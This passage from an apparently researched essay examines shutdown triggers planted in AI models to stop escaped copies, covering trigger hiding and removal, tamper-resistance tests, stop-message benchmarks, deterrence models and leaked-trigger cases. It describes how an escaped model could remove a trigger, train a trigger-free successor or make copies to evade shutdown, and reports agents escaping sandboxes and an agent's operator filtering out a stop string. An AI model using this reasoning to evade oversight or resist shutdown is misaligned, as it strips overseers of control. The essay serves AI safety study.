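This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to keep a trigger secret from the model, but the researchers had help that an escaped copy would lack. The models had already trained on reversed versions of the examples that planted their backdoors. A developer would keep its own triggered examples private, so a thief who took only the weights wouldn't get them. The researchers also knew what each backdoor did, though a model that suspected it had a shutdown trigger would know that too. Nobody has yet shown that a leading model can name a well-made trigger from its weights alone. These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the work on reversed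 examples suggests that larger models are better at naming their triggers.

### Removing a trigger that nobody has found

Better hiding solves only part of the problem because even an undetectable trigger may be removable, as Aaronson stresses. In two of his examples, an AI gets around the trigger without needing to know what it is, either by running inside software that overrides any shutdown response or by training a second AI with the same aims and no trigger.

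Chen says that resetting or retraining the weights "easily removes" backdoors, even though they are hard to detect. That seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, where training left the backdoors in place. The disagreement is mostly about the amount of retraining. Replacing every weight would certainly erase a trigger, while a little safety training may not remove it. Chen doesn't estimate how much retraining would be enough.

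Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier. Shen and colleagues studied a model that complied with harmful requests 79% of the time when its trigger was present. The model had learned to name its trigger, and training it to refuse harmful requests despite the trigger it named reduced compliance to 5%. Compliance stayed above 70% when they instead used triggers guessed by two less successful methods.

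But an existing removal technique, which they ran for comparison, got it down to 18% without using the trigger their own method had recovered. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 40% to about 37%. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a newer form of adversarial training that removed backdoors better than before without knowledge of the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* showed in 2024 that the standard methods of the time failed, but defenders have since developed others, so its result is now weaker evidence that backdoors are durable.

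There is less evidence that a trigger would survive distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one's answers. *Sleeper Agents* uses the term differently, for training some models to stop writing out their deceptive reasoning. The backdoor remained in those models. Bullwinkel and colleagues list distillation into another model among the published ways of removing backdoors. This might work because a new model that sees only ordinary answers has little chance to learn a response that never appears in them.

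An escaped model would also have trouble checking whether it had removed the trigger, because it couldn't test the trigger without knowing what it was. Safety researchers face the same difficulty. *Sleeper Agents* warns in its abstract of a "false impression of safety" when training seems to have fixed a model. To be certain the trigger was gone, an escaped model would have to train a new model from scratch.

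### What retraining would demand

Starting again would be enormously expensive. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so

total operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. By this formula, each model took about 2 × 10²² operations. The researchers did not try to match the best models, even at that size.

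To train a replacement of the same size on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Souly and colleagues normally used, an escaped model with a trillion weights would need 20 trillion tokens of text and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 5,000 times as many operations as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models required. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take nearly a year. A project of that size would be hard to hide from the owner of the chips or the company supplying the electricity. It would also be exposed to the open controls described earlier for much longer than a copy that only needed somewhere to run.

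Adjusting the existing weights takes much less computing power. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model fills 2 terabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Common methods of training every weight need around 16 bytes per weight, or about 200 such chips. Other methods train only a small set of added weights and need little more memory than running the model does. Li and colleagues planted their benign backdoors in a few minutes on one graphics processor, although their models were far smaller.

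Data would be easier to get for light retraining than for training from scratch, because a capable model can write its own examples. So the need for hardware protects a trigger only if light retraining can't remove it. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much retraining would remove a trigger from a large model that doesn't know what its trigger is.

### Making removal cost too much

A developer that can't prevent the trigger's removal might still make removal unattractive, as Aaronson asks. The nearest attempt is SEAM, a method that *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces to protect a model's refusals. A model protected by SEAM is supposed to become useless if someone trains it to answer harmful requests.

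SEAM works by setting two kinds of training against each other. Let gₐ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples, and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. Someone training the model on harmful examples moves the weights a small step of size η in the direction −gₐ. The error on ordinary examples then changes by about

−η (gₐ · g_b).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, gₐ · g_b is positive and the model gets better at both tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, so every step towards harmful answers increases the error on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model in advance to make the gradients oppose each other. It also pushes the model further from harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to the model.

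Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-2-7B. SEAM barely affected normal use. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and people could still train it for harmless tasks. The researchers then trained protected and unprotected models on 1,000 harmful examples, using larger and larger steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Higher harm scores mean more harmful answers, and higher ability scores mean better results on the general tests.

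| Size of training steps | Harm, unprotected | Ability, unprotected | Harm, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The unprotected model became harmful and lost almost none of its ability. The protected one stayed harmless, and under the most intense training its ability fell by nearly half, to about chance level on some tests. Aaronson has this kind of trade-off in mind. But Wang and colleagues did not test very large models, and they acknowledge that attacks designed to bypass SEAM need more study.

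Similar defences have done badly when other people tested them. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen, including SEAM, in *A Few Steps Further*. They found that each is designed for a limited kind of attack and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are out. They tested six of the fifteen on four models by continuing the harmful training for longer. The six included two self-destructing designs, but not SEAM. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it started, though some runs also reduced the model's general ability, as the designers had intended, and one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout. SEAM is also one of two defences discussed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

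*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had protected against tampering. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind that lowered its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. The paper also cites a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas in outside tests the best withstood several hundred.

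O'Brien and colleagues produced the most durable safeguard in these studies by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such material because they had never learned the subject, so an attacker had to teach it to them from the beginning. A shutdown trigger can't be protected this way, because the developer adds it to the model. Removing it means making the model forget a single response, which should take less work than teaching it a new subject.

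A developer could try to adapt SEAM by replacing the harmful examples with ones that teach the model to ignore its shutdown trigger. The developer could calculate the gradient because it knows the trigger, but nobody seems to have tried this. The defense would mainly work against someone who had already found the trigger and was training the model to ignore it. Training that never used the trigger might not activate the defense, but it might not remove the trigger either.

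Even if removing the trigger damaged a model's abilities, an escaped model could easily copy its weights and experiment on the duplicate. A failed attempt would waste computing time but leave the original intact. For removal to require a loss of ability, every version without the trigger would have to be less capable, however the model arrived at it. That is a much stronger requirement than SEAM is designed to meet, and it may be impossible, since a developer could presumably have trained an equally capable model without a trigger.

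### Successor models and Thompson's compiler

A model with a trigger that nobody could remove might still train a new model that lacks the trigger. A reader of Aaronson's post suggested Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* as a precedent, and Aaronson agreed that it "surely has lessons for today". The lecture describes a hidden backdoor that passes from each version of a program to the next.

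A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Thompson's rigged compiler detects when it is translating the program that checks passwords at login, and adds a secret password that always works. It also detects when it is translating a new version of the compiler, and inserts the code that does both of these things. If programmers then delete every trace of the backdoor from the source code but translate the clean source with the rigged compiler, the new compiler will still have the backdoor.

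A shutdown trigger that behaved like this would address Aaronson's example of an AI that trains a second AI, because the escaped model would unknowingly plant the trigger in its successor. It wouldn't need many documents to do this, since 250 were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a compiler writes every instruction in the next compiler and so controls everything it passes on. A model that trains another from scratch supplies only some of the inputs, such as the training text and the training program, and a long calculation produces the successor's weights. If people wrote both the text and the program, the model may have little opportunity to pass on a trigger. But a successor made by adjusting the old model's weights starts with the trigger already inside it.

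Compilers also have a good defence that AI models lack. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes the computer scientist David Wheeler's method for catching Thompson's trick. You compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler that you trust, then use the result to compile the source code again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect contains only what is in its source code. Wheeler demonstrated this on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. Training a large model rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, and no readable source code specifies what the weights should do. An escaped model therefore couldn't use a comparison like Wheeler's to check whether its successor carried a trigger.

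Yet a developer would probably not want to build a self-copying trigger even if it could. Thompson's compiler hides its additions in machine code that hardly anyone reads, but a model that passed on its trigger through training documents would have to write the trigger in them, where its successor's trainers could find it. The developer would also have to train its model to secretly plant hidden behaviour in other models, which few safety teams would want to do.

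## Whether the signal would reach escaped copies, and what the threat is worth

Even if a trigger stays hidden and survives retraining, it does nothing until an escaped copy reads the stop signal. The copy must also obey the signal, so if half of all escaped copies read it and 80% of those stop, only 40% stop overall.

Nobody has tried to trigger a shutdown in a real escaped copy. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of a test environment and broken into other people's systems, but calls full escape hypothetical. The nearest evidence comes from agents in test environments and from malicious software that people have shut down remotely.

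### How often agents obey a stop message

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether a message on a web page can stop an AI agent in the middle of a harmful task. A later revision covers newer models. The test, KillBench, has 550 malicious tasks, such as harassing someone, collecting personal details or scanning a website for security flaws. The researchers made these by rewording each of 55 requests in ten ways that tend to get past a model's refusals.

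They built four kinds of agent. The first read only text, the second could also see images of the page, the third had instructions to ignore any stop message, and the fourth used a model altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The first three kinds each ran on four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) and the fourth ran on one, making 13 combinations.

Lee and colleagues then tried four stop messages:

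- A forged command claimed to come from the platform's safety system and ordered the agent to stop.
- A legal notice banned automated visitors and cited real American, British and European laws.
- An optimised string looked like nonsense, but a search program had chosen it because it made a small model refuse.
- AutoGuard, which AI models wrote and an automated search selected, tried to convince the agent that nobody had authorised its task.

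The message always appeared on the second page an agent opened, so every agent that had not already refused its task saw it. KillBench therefore holds delivery fixed and measures compliance alone. The main score leaves out agents that refused before seeing the message:

halt rate = share that stopped on reading the message ÷ (1 − share that had already refused).

For example, the text-only agent running on GPT-5.2 refused 24.18% of the tasks unprompted and stopped after reading AutoGuard in another 62.75%. Its halt rate among the tasks it had not refused unprompted was about 83% (0.6275 ÷ 0.7582).

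The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which GPT-5.2 did 250 legitimate tasks on pages that carried the messages.

| Stop message | Halt rate, all 13 combinations | Halt rate, agents told to ignore it | Halt rate, model altered not to refuse | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 16.4% | 39.5% | 22.00% |
| Forged command | 46.3% | 7.7% | 36.4% | 0.80% |
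| Legal notice | 22.6% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 3.4% | 0% | 48.39% |

AutoGuard's best result was 98.11%, against the agent that could see images and ran on Grok-4.3. Its average was less than half that, and it fell to 16.4% when the agents had instructions to ignore such messages. Results also varied widely by model. Averaged over all the messages, GPT-5.2 stopped 46% of the time and Gemma4 only 9%.

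The messages also stopped agents doing nothing wrong. With AutoGuard on the page, GPT-5.2 completed 22.00% of its legitimate tasks, down from 78.66%. The forged command and the legal notice prevented nearly all legitimate work. Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the four messages is ready to use as a selective kill switch.

The optimised string tests Chen's suggestion that a developer could search for an input that stops an escaped model without having planted anything. Lee and colleagues suspected that the string did badly because they had optimised it on one model and used it on others, but even on the original model, in the same setting, it stopped only 14% of similar tasks and 2.4% of different ones. A developer would have the escaped model's exact weights, which helps, but wouldn't know what other text the new host's software puts around the string.

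None of the models in KillBench had a planted trigger. Its halt rates measure how often models obey a request or order to stop, whereas a planted trigger is meant to work whether or not the model would agree. Li and colleagues' triggers rarely failed, so halt rates could be much higher with a trigger. KillBench is therefore only an analogy for shutdown triggers, though it shows what can go wrong with delivery and how hard it is to stop only the right agents. It also covers only web agents, and Lee and colleagues ran each combination once.

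A planted trigger could also stop copies that haven't escaped. Other companies' models would ignore it, but every copy of the developer's own model would respond to it, including those serving paying customers. If the developer posted the trigger on a popular website, customers' agents would stop along with the escaped ones.

The developer could prevent this by deleting the trigger from everything its own servers pass to the model. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a similar filter to stop outsiders from using a phrase that tells a model its makers are being honest. But a filter has to recognise the trigger, so more people and machines would handle the secret.

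### Getting the signal to a copy

Chen thinks making every copy run the shutdown command would be as hard as finding every copy. That seems too pessimistic, because a developer doesn't have to know where a copy is if it can put the signal somewhere the copy will check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that locating copies could be "effectively impossible" if they run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. A public signal might still reach those copies.

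Suppose one in every thousand pages that a copy reads contains the trigger. The chance that it has met the trigger after n pages is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% after a thousand pages and 99% after about 4,600. A busy agent could read that many in a few days. But no developer can put text on a thousandth of the web without a lot of help.

Lee and colleagues suggest that companies that deliver web pages for many sites could insert stop messages automatically. They also suggest using the messages only where an agent could do serious harm, such as on payment pages. To reach escaped copies, a developer might place the messages on services that a copy needs to keep running. *Technical Requirements* lists cloud computing, online finance and freelance work platforms as services that could check their customers' identities more strictly to slow the spread of rogue AI. The same companies could put a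 trigger on their sign-up pages, though each would have to keep it secret until it was needed.

Even a well-placed signal can fail to reach the model. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent may never open the page that contains it, the agent's software may drop the message when it converts the page to text, or the page may be too long for the model to read all of it.

Chen also raises the possibility that a model might spread its weights over many machines, so that shutting down one would not stop the model. This is a problem for a trigger that makes one machine run an exit command. It should matter less for a trigger that makes the model give blank replies, because the machines calculate each reply together.

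People have sent stop signals to malicious software on thousands of machines, with mostly encouraging results. In August 2023 someone sent one to Mozi, a botnet that had been breaking into hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices a year. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, found that the sender transmitted the signal eight times and signed it with the correct private key. The devices then replaced the original program with a stripped-down version. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reported that only a small fraction of the bots kept working.

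The signature worked much as it would in Goldwasser and colleagues' first design, where the model stops only for whoever holds the key. However, Mozi's devices checked a shared network for instructions, while an escaped model has no reason to stay in contact with its former developer.

French police and the security company Sekoia had a similar opportunity with PlugX, a spying program that accepted a command to delete itself. Working with them, the FBI removed it from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine court warrants, the first in August 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. But Security Affairs quotes Sekoia's warning that a single command could never remove every copy. Some were on isolated networks, and others on USB sticks that nobody had plugged in. Similarly, model weights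 on a disconnected disk can't receive a signal, so no trigger can stop anyone from starting the model up later.

Security measures can also block a stop signal. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom in 2017, stopped on newly infected machines if it got a reply from a certain web address. After a researcher registered the address, the SANS Internet Storm Center advised companies to make sure their networks could reach it. If a company had blocked the address as suspicious, WannaCry would not have stopped on its newly infected machines.

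Escaped copies would be harder to stop than agents on a company's own machines, and companies don't always stop those quickly. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got online from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 20 breakout in which the company's kill switch failed.

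### Stopping every copy

A stop signal that works on nearly every copy may still leave one running. Suppose a model has made 100 copies of itself. The trigger has a 70% chance of having survived in the weights, and if it has, each copy has a 99% chance of receiving the signal and stopping, independently of the others. These figures are invented, but they are generous. The chance of stopping all 100 copies is

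0.7 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 × 0.366 ≈ 26%.

With one copy, the chance would be 69%. With a thousand, it would be about 3 in 100,000.

The 0.7 chance that the trigger survives appears only once in the calculation because the copies share their weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a laboratory study, each new copy had the full weights and no longer depended on the machine it came from. Either all the copies have the trigger or, if someone removed it before the copying began, none do. If each copy instead had an independent 70% chance of keeping the trigger, the chance of stopping all 100 would be practically zero. The trigger could survive in some copies and not others if their hosts later retrained them in different ways.

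Delivery is different because each copy reads its own text. One might be searching for work online while another does calculations and opens no web pages. But their chances of receiving the signal are still partly correlated, since copies doing similar jobs may visit the same sites. If the signal reached either all 100 copies or none, the chance of stopping them all would return to 69%. The real figure would probably be between 26% and 69%.

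Sending the signal repeatedly could help. If each broadcast stopped 90% of the remaining copies at random, two broadcasts would stop 99% and three would stop 99.9%. Three broadcasts would raise the chance of stopping all 100 copies to 63%. More broadcasts could not raise it above 70%, because the signal doesn't work if the trigger is gone. Repeated broadcasts also can't stop a copy that never reads anything from outside.

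A trigger that has worked once may not work again. When a copy goes silent, its host can find the trigger by looking up the last thing the copy read. Anyone running a surviving copy could then block that text. If the developer can calculate new triggers from a key, blocking one doesn't block the next, but the first broadcast would still reveal that someone was trying to stop the copies. WannaCry's switch worked only briefly for a similar reason. SecurityWeek reported that versions with different addresses soon appeared, followed by some with no switch.

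The developer might also never learn whether the broadcast had worked, because a copy that has stopped looks the same from outside as one that is still running but quiet. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody has copied leaked weights further, even in the easier case where they have reached only a limited group of people.

Even one surviving copy would matter a great deal. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 128 after a week. Stopping 99 out of 100 would still be worthwhile, because it would end most of the immediate damage and give people a few days to prepare. But they would then face copies that had been through one shutdown attempt.

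### When a threat would deter a model

A trigger might also discourage a model from escaping in the first place. Suppose the model gains G if it acts and nobody stops it, loses L if somebody does, and gets 0 if it stays quiet. If it believes that its chance of being stopped is q, it expects acting to be worth

(1 − q)G − qL.

This is less than 0, the value of staying quiet, only if

q > G / (G + L).

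With G = 10 and L = 5, the threat deters the model only if it believes it has more than a two in three chance of being stopped. That threshold rises with the size of the prize. If G were 95 and L stayed at 5, the model would have to be more than 95% sure of being stopped.

Making copies weakens the threat. Suppose the model knows the figures in the example above and cares only that at least one copy keeps running. With a single copy, the chance of being stopped is 69%, just above the two thirds needed to deter it. With five copies, the chance of losing all of them falls below that threshold, so the model does better by trying to escape. A threat that would deter a model from escaping as a single copy could encourage it to make more copies first.

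This calculation assumes that a model weighs possible losses against possible gains. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control, because its incentives and decision-making may differ from a human enemy's.

There is little evidence from real models about whether threats deter them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI misbehaviour, finds no recorded case of an AI system holding back because it expected punishment. It finds two parallels to "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders change how they offend rather than whether they do. In one, training that put pressure on a model's written reasoning made that reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Punishment during training differs from a threat of shutdown, but the finding suggests that a threatened model might learn to escape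 more carefully.

### Secrecy against deterrence

The q in the formula is what the model believes, whether or not it is true. Even an excellent trigger cannot deter a model that has no idea such triggers exist, though it can still stop the model. A developer who plants nothing can deter the model by convincing it that it carries a trigger, but the bluff cannot stop a model that escapes anyway.

| | Model suspects nothing | Model believes it has a trigger |
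|---|---|---|
| **Trigger planted** | Can stop the model but not deter it | Can do both, but the model may take precautions |
| **No trigger planted** | Can do neither | Can deter the model until it calls the bluff |

Complete secrecy may no longer be possible. Aaronson's proposal has been online since 2022, and models learn from text on the web, so a capable model could suspect that it has a trigger without being told. The developer can still keep secret which models have triggers and what the triggers are. President Trump has hinted at something similar in public. According to Axios, he said of AI systems that "we always have something to stop them", without explaining what it was.

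Announcing that triggers exist could be useful even if nobody ever sent one. A model that thought any web page might shut it down would have a reason to avoid outside text. But an escaped copy can't do much without it. It couldn't answer a customer's email, use an unfamiliar online service or learn how people were responding to its escape. Any precautions it took against triggers would use up time or money.

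The same wariness of its inputs could make a model worse at its job before any escape. It might skim documents, refuse to open links or ask for unnecessary confirmation. Announcing a trigger would also give the model a reason to look for it while developers still thought the model was behaving well. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so the case for announcing a trigger rests on reasoning alone.

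### Whether a threat makes a model act sooner

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows mathematically how a risk of shutdown could provoke an AI whose goals conflict with its makers'. If the AI cooperates, it earns a reward r at every step, but at each step there is a chance p that people shut it down for good. If it seizes control, it pays a single cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. The two choices are then worth

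cooperating: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

seizing control: γr / (1 − γ) − C.

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore does better by seizing control if C is less than about 49r, or 49 steps' reward. If p is 0, cooperating is worth 100r and the AI gains nothing by seizing control. In this model, even a small constant risk of shutdown is enough to start a conflict. Saklakov adds that if seizing control is worthwhile at all, the AI should do it at once, because waiting only exposes it to more risk.

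However, Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and removes all risk of shutdown. A trigger in the weights would stay with the AI after it had seized control. In a slight extension of the model, if the AI believes there is a chance q that a trigger would stop it immediately afterwards, seizing control is worth 99r(1 − q) − C. Even if C were zero, seizing control would be worse than cooperating once q passed about 49%.

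A trigger therefore gives a model much less reason to escape than an ordinary off switch does, unless the model thinks it could remove the trigger more easily after escaping. In that case the threat could backfire, because the model would want to escape early to have more time to remove the trigger.

If a developer announced that it would retrain a model next month to add a trigger, the model would have a reason to escape before then. A developer that wanted to deter escape would do better to plant the trigger before the model was capable of escaping, and announce it only once it was in place.

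### Whether a threat costs trust

A threat works only if the model believes it, and models have good reasons to doubt what their developers tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to models in tests, and that developers control much of what models see. A company could show a model recordings of its copies shutting down, but the model might reasonably suspect that the recordings were fake. Demonstrating the real trigger to the model would be more convincing but would reveal what the trigger is.

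Forethought wants models to be able to trust their makers so that the two can make deals, such as a reward for a model that admits its goals are not what its developers intended. A deal like this could make a threat more effective. If a model gets B for staying quiet instead of 0, the threat deters it when

q > (G − B) / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 5, raising B from 0 to 4 lowers the required chance of being stopped from 67% to 40%. A developer with an unreliable trigger might therefore gain more from making a credible offer than from improving the trigger.

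Secret triggers could undermine such offers if models concluded that they couldn't trust their makers about anything. Redwood Research thinks developers can avoid this by keeping honest negotiations clearly separate from misleading statements about safety measures. Developers could also tell a model that some of what it has read about its safety measures is false, without saying which parts. Redwood Research does not consider this deception, and expects the model's uncertainty to preserve most of the benefit. For triggers, a company could admit that it plants them in some models and refuse to say which.

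Forethought and Redwood Research both propose marking honest messages with a special string that the model learns to trust. A model that knew its makers also planted shutdown strings might be reluctant to read any unusual string from them, including the one meant to reassure it. Forethought's proposal also faces a version of the secrecy problem, because publishing the honesty markers would help convince models that the policy was real but would make the markers easier for outsiders to misuse.

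*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects bargaining with AIs altogether. It argues that an AI that promised humanity a share of the future in return for being allowed to grow into a superintelligence would break its word once it no longer needed people's help. This is a strong objection to deals in which people give up control first and wait for their share, but a weaker one to deals that reward a model step by step while its developers can still switch it off.

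## Whether others would find the trigger first

A shutdown trigger works no matter who sends it, so a criminal or a hostile government that got hold of one could use it on copies that had never escaped, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. No AI company is known to have put a shutdown trigger in a commercial model, so nobody knows how long one would stay secret. But from 2025 until the spring of 2026, a publicly documented string of characters stopped Anthropic's Claude models, and people soon began using it for their own purposes.

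### The string that stopped Claude

Claude's replies reach a customer's software in small pieces, as the model produces them. Separate programs called classifiers check for forbidden content and can cut a reply off partway through, so programmers who build on Claude have to make sure their software can handle an interrupted reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of technical documentation, gave them a string that triggered a refusal, so they could test this without writing a dangerous request.

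The stop almost certainly came from Anthropic's serving system and not from Claude's weights. The documentation listed refusals by classifiers separately from refusals by the model itself, and it offered the string as a way to test the classifier kind. The string worked well against ordinary customers, but it would probably have done nothing to stolen Claude weights running on other machines, because the classifiers would not have been there.

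Some website owners used the string to keep Claude out. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-written spam, put it on every page of a personal site. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page formatted it as computer code. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one, so Aphyr expected the block to take a few days to take effect. When a reader complained that publicising the trick would lead somebody to filter the string out, Aphyr replied that the string was already in Anthropic's documentation.

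In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor used the string on an AI agent that ran on Claude and had been writing articles as TomWikiAssist, against Wikipedia's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the editor posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding.

The agent, which blogs under the name clawtom, gives its own account in *The Refusal String Attack*. It says its scheduled session stopped without an error message every time it fetched its Wikipedia talk page, and the logs showed only violations of Anthropic's usage policy. Its operator first removed its Wikipedia task, which didn't help because text from earlier runs was still in its working memory. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then changed the agent's software to replace the string before Claude could read it.

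About a week after the first attempt, an editor posted the string again and the agent carried on. In *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026), the agent describes the posting as a failed attempt to manipulate it. The agent also proposed adding the filter to the agent software for all users, and The Wikipedian reports that it posted about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A transcript on Traces shows that Clawdbot, another agent program, also stripped the string from users' messages.

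Saboteurs could have used the string as well. Frichette warned in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get it into a support ticket, a log file or a shared document could halt a business process that depended on Claude. If the software saved the conversation and resent it with each request, a single copy of the string would block every later request until somebody removed it. A customer could also stop an automated compliance check by pasting the string into its own records.

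By May 13, 2026, the test string no longer appeared in Anthropic's documentation page *Streaming refusals*. Frichette reports that it had also stopped working by that month. Anthropic could withdraw the string for every customer at once because it controlled the servers. A developer whose planted trigger leaked would instead have to retrain the model and replace every copy its customers were running.

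Anthropic had published the string, so the episode is little evidence of how well a company can keep a secret. It shows that people quickly find other uses for a stop signal once they know it, and that the signal works only briefly against an operator who has noticed it.

### Malware that makes AI scanners refuse

In June 2026 security researchers found malware whose makers tried to stop AI models without any special string. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious software packages that steal passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. The harmful file opened with a long comment, which a computer skips when it runs the file but an AI scanner reads. The comment was about nuclear and biological weapons, according to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026).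 Its writers apparently hoped the scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code.

ESET, a security company, found a Russia-aligned group using the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group's comment was a request for help building a nuclear weapon.

The bait works on some AI services. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave one malicious file to several models in several ways. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked the answer when Cohen reached Gemini through Google's programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on Cohen's own computer all read the file to the end and recognised it as malicious. In some blocked replies, the model had begun to describe the malware before the filter deleted its answer.

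*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports an experiment from two months earlier that found the opposite. Text about weapons had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which treated it as dead code or attempted manipulation in all seven tests. The model did refuse to read some files that contained realistic malware, and prompts framed around security could make it refuse even when there was no malware. The two studies used different files and settings, and Cohen expects results to change as companies adjust their filters. Socket adds that conventional detection methods, which don't use a language model, still catch the malware.

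Refusal bait is therefore an unreliable way to stop a model. A leaked shutdown trigger would be much more reliable, because the developers would have trained the model to stop when it encountered the trigger.

### Dual_EC and the Juniper break-in

The best-documented case of outsiders taking over a planted weakness involves Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Anyone who can predict the numbers a computer uses to make its keys can read what it encrypts.

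Dual_EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number somebody multiplied it by is practically impossible. The method uses two fixed, public points, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Writing x(…) for the first coordinate of a point, each step gives

output = x(sQ)

next secret = x(sP).

The output should reveal nothing about the next secret. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked them so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. Then

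d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Someone who knows d can recover the point sQ from an output, multiply it by d to get the next secret, and then compute every later output. The standard version drops 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try the roughly 65,000 possibilities and use the next output to check which one is right. Nobody else can tell from the points whether someone knows such a d.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had pushed for Dual_EC to become an official standard. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) notes that researchers had raised doubts about it by 2005, yet the security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries. According to *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025), it was common knowledge among cryptographers by 2007 that the design could contain a backdoor, but it stayed in the standard until 2014. Documents that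 Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA finally discredited it when they were published in 2013.

Juniper Networks had used Dual_EC in its NetScreen networking devices, which protect VPNs, the encrypted connections between a company's offices and its remote staff. Juniper had replaced the standard's Q with its own, which should have made any d the NSA held useless. In December 2015 the company announced that an attacker had changed its source code. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) explains that the attacker had replaced Juniper's Q with a different point. According to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), the resulting backdoor was open from 2012 to 2015.

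Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered Juniper's software to find out how this worked. The devices should have passed Dual_EC's output through a second random-number generator, which would have hidden it, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. An intruder who knew the d for the new point could therefore record VPN traffic and decrypt it without accessing the devices again.

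Juniper's product already contained a lock that some secret number would open, so the intruders could replace it with a lock that opened to their own number, without knowing the NSA's secret. The signature-based triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues designed would be vulnerable to a similar attack. The model would contain a public key for checking shutdown signals, and an intruder in the developer's training systems could replace that key with another. The developer could detect the replacement by testing whether its own trigger still worked on the finished model, but that test would not reveal a second key added alongside the first.

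The comparison overstates the risk of shutdown triggers in two ways. The intruders at Juniper only had to change a number in ordinary source code, whereas changing a trigger stored in a model's weights takes further training or skilled editing. People can also use a decryption backdoor unnoticed for years, while a model that stops working usually attracts attention.

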